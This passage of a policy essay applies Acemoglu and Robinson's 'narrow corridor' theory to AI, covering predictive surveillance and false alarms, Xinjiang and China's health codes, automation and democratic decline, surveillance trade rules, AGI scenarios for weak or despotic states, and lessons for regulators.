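Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that such information lets a government pick out its opponents in advance. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide what score triggers an alarm. Lowering that threshold catches more opponents but also flags more innocent people. This trade-off is severe because serious opponents are rare.

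In an invented example, 1,000 people in a population of 10 million are organising against the government. With a low threshold, the system catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. With a high threshold, it catches 60 per cent and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers caught | 990 | 600 |
| Organisers missed | 10 | 400 |
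| Innocent people flagged | about 100,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 9 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that "no amount of processing power" can change this arithmetic. A better system that still caught 99 per cent of organisers but wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of everyone else would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and about half of its alarms would be correct. Even the low threshold in the table is useful to the police. It narrows 10 million people to a list of about 101,000, which informers and detectives could then work through. Anyone on the list is roughly a hundred times as likely to be an organiser as a person chosen at random.

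Their other reasons for doubt are stronger because better software does not remove them. People who know what the system looks for change their slang or leave their phones at home, so a model trained on last year's behaviour goes out of date. Local officials also distort the data, as they do growth figures. They hide incidents when their superiors want stability and inflate threats when their superiors want vigilance.

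The argument also depends on false alarms harming the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to cause resentment and eventually force the government to back down. Their main example is the health code that China used during the pandemic, which gave each person a colour. A red code could confine somebody to their home without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. After protests in several cities in November 2022, the government dropped most of its restrictions on 7 December. But the protesters were also angry about the lockdowns themselves, and the economy was under strain, so it is hard to know how much the health code's errors contributed.

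Xinjiang is evidence that a despotic state can tolerate a very large number of false alarms. The authorities there fed police and phone data into a system meant to identify "extremism" and used the results to sort people for prison, indoctrination or surveillance. The Ideas Letter cites estimates that they detained up to a tenth of the region's 11 million non-Han people, or around a million. That is ten times the number of false alarms at the low threshold in the example, which has a population of about the same size. Any limit on errors in Xinjiang would have had to be political, and the people affected had too little power to impose one.

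Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the state already knows whom it wants. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the health codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The officials knew who the depositors were, so they did not need to predict who might be disloyal. Facial recognition similarly helps the police by putting names to the faces in a crowd. The results of *AI-tocracy* are therefore compatible with the threshold argument.

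The legibility argument was already weak on who people are and where they go, and the evidence on facial recognition therefore weakens it further there. It is still hard to predict what people would do if they stopped being afraid, as Iran's government discovered. The government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, yet millions of people joined the protests of January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence rather than to its technology.

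## Acemoglu's later warnings and the governance of AI

AI has only a small part in "The Narrow Corridor". Acemoglu applied the theory to AI later, mostly without Robinson, and most directly in *Nobel Laureate* (2024), a foreword for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. There he reprints Figure 1 and describes how democracies inside the corridor are weakening while despotic states outside it are getting better at resisting their own societies. He attributes the despotic states' growing resistance to China's rise, AI and related technologies, and the weakness of the democracies themselves.

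As evidence of AI's role, Acemoglu cites *AI-tocracy* and related research, which supports a narrower claim. It shows that facial recognition helps Chinese police when protest is likely, but not that AI has helped despotic governments in general last longer.

There is broader evidence that democracies are in decline, though little of it concerns AI. Freedom House, which rates political freedom around the world, recorded declines in 60 countries in 2021 and improvements in 25. In international surveys, the share of people with a positive view of democracy fell from 60 per cent in the mid-1990s to 50 per cent. Acemoglu explains the fall with a study in which he and four other economists found that people who have lived under a democracy support it more, but only if it brought them things like growth, peace, honest government, decent public services and low inequality.

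A democracy that fails in these ways also loses the trust that the Red Queen effect depends on, and Acemoglu expects AI to make such failures more likely.

### How AI could weaken a democratic society

Acemoglu's longest-standing worry is about work. In *Written Testimony* (2023), prepared for a United States Senate committee, he points out that automation was also rapid in the three decades after the Second World War. Wages still rose because new technology created new tasks for workers as well as removing old ones. Since about 1980 it has mostly removed tasks, and he attributes more than half of the growth in American wage inequality to automation. Places that lost jobs to robots or to Chinese imports became more polarised and gave more support to extreme candidates.

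That evidence comes from older technologies, so the claim about AI is an extrapolation. In August 2026, Acemoglu still saw little sign of wide adoption outside coding, according to *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He fears a much larger shock than any in the data. He told Lichtenberg that liberal democracy could not survive if more than half the population became jobless and felt dispensable.

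A second mechanism is the distortion of public debate, which Acemoglu considers more fundamental than the use of AI by autocrats. The foreword cites "Harms of AI", his chapter in an Oxford handbook, on this point. Most large platforms depend on advertising, which earns more when people stay longer, so their algorithms favour whatever holds attention, often material that makes people angry or envious. Acemoglu told the Senate that generative AI would probably make such manipulation easier, although he conceded that the evidence was not conclusive. Distorted debate moves a democracy to the left on the book's diagram even if officials do nothing, because people who distrust one another find it harder to act together.

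He does not think information technology always works this way. Printed pamphlets helped bring about the English Civil War, but Thomas Cromwell and Napoleon used the press to centralise power. Taiwan has used digital tools on a large scale to make government more transparent and gather citizens' views on policy.

Surveillance, the third mechanism, involves companies as well as states. *Will Democracies Stand Up to Big Brother?* (Johnson, Acemoglu and Barmack 2023) describes an app that Amazon requires its delivery workers to install. The app scores their driving, and some drivers report that it tracks them off duty. By one estimate, 60 per cent of large employers were tracking workers with digital tools by 2023, double the share at the start of the pandemic.

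When software can mark an employee for dismissal for reasons nobody can examine, the employee's situation closely fits the book's definition of dominance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* argues that liberal constitutions leave invasive surveillance to competing private companies more than they prevent it. Competition protects workers who can move to an employer that does not use such surveillance, but those employers are becoming harder to find.

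### Why a despotic government might welcome AI

Rulers have often blocked new technology out of fear. The rulers of the Habsburg and Russian empires resisted railways and factories because they expected revolution to follow. Acemoglu presents a simple model of this choice in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity* (2025), a paper based on his Nobel lecture.

An elite that blocks a new technology earns *C* in every period. If it allows the technology and stays in power, it earns a higher amount, *A*. But there is a probability *p* that the change will cost it power after the first period, and from then on it earns only *B*, which is less than *C*. The weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one is δ, between 0 and 1. Averaged over time, the elite does better to block the technology if

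*C* > *A* − δ*p*(*A* − *B*)

With invented values of 1 for *C*, 1.3 for *A* and 0.4 for *B*, an even chance of losing power and a δ of 0.9, allowing the technology is worth about 0.9, so the elite blocks it. Acemoglu adds that an elite may instead allow the technology but increase repression and surveillance, which lowers its income somewhat but also lowers the risk of losing power. If *A* falls to 1.2 and *p* to 0.2, allowing the technology is worth about 1.06, and the elite accepts it.

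Acemoglu does not apply this part of the model to China, but it may explain why the Chinese government has promoted AI, whereas the Habsburgs held back railways. AI can supply the surveillance that makes adopting it safe for the government. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2022 model, patient players always end up in balance, but in this one a patient elite is more resistant to change because it cares more about the power it might lose.

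The same paper suggests that AI could be a "critical juncture", a disruption in which small differences between countries' institutions lead to large differences later. If that is right, rules will matter more when democracies adopt them early.

### Redirecting AI and rebuilding trust

Acemoglu's main economic remedy is to change what companies build. According to IWB Blog's *Could AI Help Remake Liberal Democracy* (2026), his examples of "pro-worker AI" include a tool that helps electricians find faults in a complicated grid and one that assesses pupils' quiz answers and suggests how a teacher could divide the class. In the Senate testimony, he proposed federal funding for such tools, perhaps through a new agency modelled on the National Institutes of Health.

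He also wants to equalise taxes on labour and on equipment and software. American firms and workers together pay 25 to 30 per cent on labour, against about 5 per cent on equipment and software. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $115 in software. Labour is cheaper before tax, but taxes of 25 and 5 per cent raise the costs to $125 and about $121, so the firm automates. Equal rates would remove that incentive.

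Other proposals in the testimony concern business models. A tax on digital advertising would make room for services funded by subscriptions or donations, and property rights over personal data would make that data more expensive to collect. The federal workplace safety agency could limit how much employers monitor their workers, and antitrust action could reduce the dominance of a few firms.

The case for pro-worker AI depends on people remaining useful. In 2023 Acemoglu told the Senate that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at all mental tasks, was not feasible within several decades. By August 2026 he was praising AI's mathematical proofs, and he told Lichtenberg that only someone with their "head in the sand" could still dismiss the models as parrots. An AI assistant for electricians raises their wages only while employers need electricians. If AI learns to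 do whole jobs, better tools will not preserve workers' bargaining power for long, and workers will depend more on the safety net and the redistribution that Acemoglu also supports.

The 2024 foreword proposes three political remedies, none of which is a rule about AI. Democracies must perform better to regain public support. Institutions must answer more to citizens and less to technocrats, within limits that protect minorities. Civil society must defend freedom, beginning with freedom of speech.

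Acemoglu develops this in *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, published in August 2026, which argues that liberalism began as a challenge to power and never adjusted to holding it. He wants a "working-class liberalism" rooted in communities and focused on jobs and public services. *Retooling to help democracy revive* (Dizikes, 2026) quotes him describing trade unions as a form of local government that is hard to imagine under authoritarian rule. Unions would add directly to society's power, but they also need technology that creates new tasks for workers. *Technology and inequality in the past and the future* (Acemoglu, 2023) argues that without such tasks, collective bargaining would only have encouraged more automation.

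His own theory explains why this will be difficult. Companies that profit from advertising and automation will resist, and on his account AI is weakening the citizens who would have to overcome them. He can point to the Progressive Era, when Americans passed antitrust laws and an income tax against the wishes of powerful corporations. Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more optimistic still, arguing in *Liberalism Forever* that people who see humanity's path as narrow underestimate how liberal institutions have steered societies past previously predicted crises. But the Progressive reformers had industrial workers who could strike, and widespread automation would take away that leverage.

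### Admitting only goods that meet surveillance safeguards

Johnson and colleagues propose two measures aimed at surveillance itself. Governments would limit patents on surveillance technology, which would discourage investment in it, at least in countries where patents matter. Democracies would also allow only products that comply fully with surveillance safeguards into their markets, so manufacturers that watched their workers too closely would lose customers and repressive governments would lose export income. They present this trade rule as correcting a mistake, because the market access that the United States and Europe gave China in the 1990s and early 2000s did not make it more democratic.

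Customs officers could not enforce the rule by looking at the goods, because a shirt sewn under a camera is the same as any other shirt. Somebody would have to inspect the factory, and probably the mill that wove the cloth. Johnson and colleagues name no inspector or standard, and they do not expect China to cooperate. A tariff is far simpler to enforce, because customs needs to know only where a product comes from. Even so, supply chains rerouted around American tariffs on Chinese goods, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*.

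They also do not estimate the cost. China controls roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply of rare earths and has already restricted their export. A condition on everything its factories make would provoke a stronger response than tariffs did, and consumers in democracies would pay part of the cost.

The rule would also miss much of the surveillance it targets, because a factory could remove its cameras and keep its American customers while the police outside continued to use cameras. Rodrik (2025) argues in *How To Respond To Chinese Imports* that each motive for restricting trade calls for a separate strategy, and that security measures should stay limited to the goods that matter for security. The surveillance condition combines three motives: concern for foreign workers, for people under repressive governments, and for the safety of democracies.

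Controls on surveillance AI itself would be better targeted. Researchers who study the trade in this technology proposed in the Taipei Times (2024) that governments regulate it like other goods that harm third parties. Democracies could then stop their own companies from equipping foreign police forces, but they could not stop Chinese companies from doing so.

The import condition would at least force democracies to settle their own standards for surveillance. Johnson and colleagues object to surveillance that "we would not countenance at home", but employers at home already carry out a great deal of such surveillance.

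### Danger on both sides of the corridor

Acemoglu's warnings about AI mostly concern societies that become too weak. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, use the corridor to argue that AI could also leave the state too weak. They assume a more powerful AI than he usually does, one that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

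In their account, the path to a Despotic Leviathan begins when AI makes monitoring cheap. Police now review footage after somebody reports a crime, but a model could watch every camera continuously. The state could then punish every small offence, including those officers have always ignored. In 2022 Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Enforcing existing laws that strictly against people would make many of them oppressive, even if their wording stayed the same.

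AGI could also replace officials, which would leave decisions to the few people who control the system. This would remove staff who might refuse an order or, like Snowden, tell the public about it.

An Absent Leviathan could result if citizens and private groups adopt AI faster than governments do. People could use AI to create false identities and set up financial arrangements too complicated for officials to follow, and billions of software agents could produce more activity than any agency can track. The state would be less able to make sense of what people were doing, even as its cameras improved. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III*, slow governments will by default break up or shrink to a few core functions. Bullock, in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, describes a dilemma in which criminals get ahead of a government that adopts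 AI too slowly and surveillance grows under one that adopts it too fast.

This second danger does not fit the book's diagram well. Acemoglu and Robinson's Absent Leviathan exists where society is strong, as among the Tiv. A criminal group with powerful AI can weaken the state without making ordinary people better at acting together. A technology company more powerful than the government is even harder to place, because Acemoglu and Robinson count economic elites on the state's axis. Bullock and colleagues would see the country moving towards an absent state, but on the book's axes it would move up towards a despotic one.

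Acemoglu's remedy is to steer companies away from pursuing AGI. Bullock and colleagues expect it to arrive and want governments to use it, with people overseeing the decisions and researchers finding ways to explain how the systems reach them. They recommend encryption and other privacy tools against state surveillance, but would allow the authorities to break that privacy under defined conditions. They also address a problem that Acemoglu largely leaves aside, a state too incompetent to keep up. American tax authorities, for example, have audited many poor families partly because their simple returns suited crude software. Better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

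The two approaches conflict most clearly over participation. Bullock and colleagues consider "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that would give those citizens' views to the government or even vote on their behalf. Officials would learn more about what people want, but the Red Queen effect depends on people who know how to organise, and citizens who leave politics to software would get out of practice at organising. Bullock and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they ask how such delegation would affect human dignity.

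They present scenarios but do not measure how likely either danger is. They do point out that some limits on state surveillance would also protect people who use AI to commit crimes, a drawback Acemoglu seldom discusses.

### A race without a finish

Pierre Lemieux, an economist who reviewed "The Narrow Corridor" for the Cato Institute, objects to the Red Queen effect. He argues that if state and society both keep growing stronger, the race must end with a state that has total power over society and a society that has total power to resist it, which is impossible. Individuals will have lost long before then, in his view, because every increase in state power brings new bans and obligations. He borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a master lets 100 slaves decide everything about their lives by vote. None of them is free, even though each controls one per cent of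 every slave's life, including his own.

In the book, Acemoglu and Robinson answer that the state has to grow to meet new demands, and that liberty survives as long as society's power to control the state grows too. Their formal model also avoids the literal contradiction. In the model, capacity has a maximum, and the race stops when both sides reach it. Society's capacity, *x*, means being able to win about half the time, rather than total power to resist.

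The example of the slaves is harder to answer, because it concerns what a society does with power once it has it. AI makes this problem more practical, since a majority could vote for the perfect enforcement that Bullock and colleagues describe, and a better organised society might get it sooner. In the 2024 foreword, Acemoglu calls for constitutional limits and a firm commitment to minority rights alongside wider participation. This is a reasonable reply to Lemieux, but it relies on the kind of institutional guardrail that Acemoglu considers insufficient on its own in the same foreword.

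### What a regulator could do with the argument

Acemoglu writes that democracy "is almost always in need of defense by the people". A regulator cannot put that into effect directly, because a government that organises its own critics will end up controlling them. Regulators of facial recognition have to decide who may use it, how many errors to accept and how long to keep the images, and the theory provides no answers to those questions.

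The principle of "trust and verify" can help in choosing between rules that otherwise look equally good. Suppose a city wants to stop its police from misusing facial recognition. It could appoint an internal auditor to review searches in secret, or it could publish the number and purpose of the searches, tell people afterwards that the police had looked for them, and let them sue. Both might prevent the same amount of misuse in the first year, but the second fits the principle much better because people outside the police learn what is happening and can respond when the technology changes.

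The same reasoning supports a less prominent proposal by Johnson and colleagues. Employers would have to disclose any AI they use to track or punish workers and explain how it makes recommendations, and workers dismissed because of it could contest the decision. The proposal needs no foreign inspectors, and it gives unions something specific to bargain over.

The theory helps least where society is divided. Acemoglu wants civil society groups to put free speech above other concerns and criticises those that have tried to silence opposing voices. Some of those groups would reply that they are defending democracy against the distorted debate he warns about. A regulator deciding whether platforms must remove AI-generated falsehoods will hear from organised citizens on both sides. Because the theory has only a single measure of society's strength, it gives the regulator no reason to prefer either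 side.
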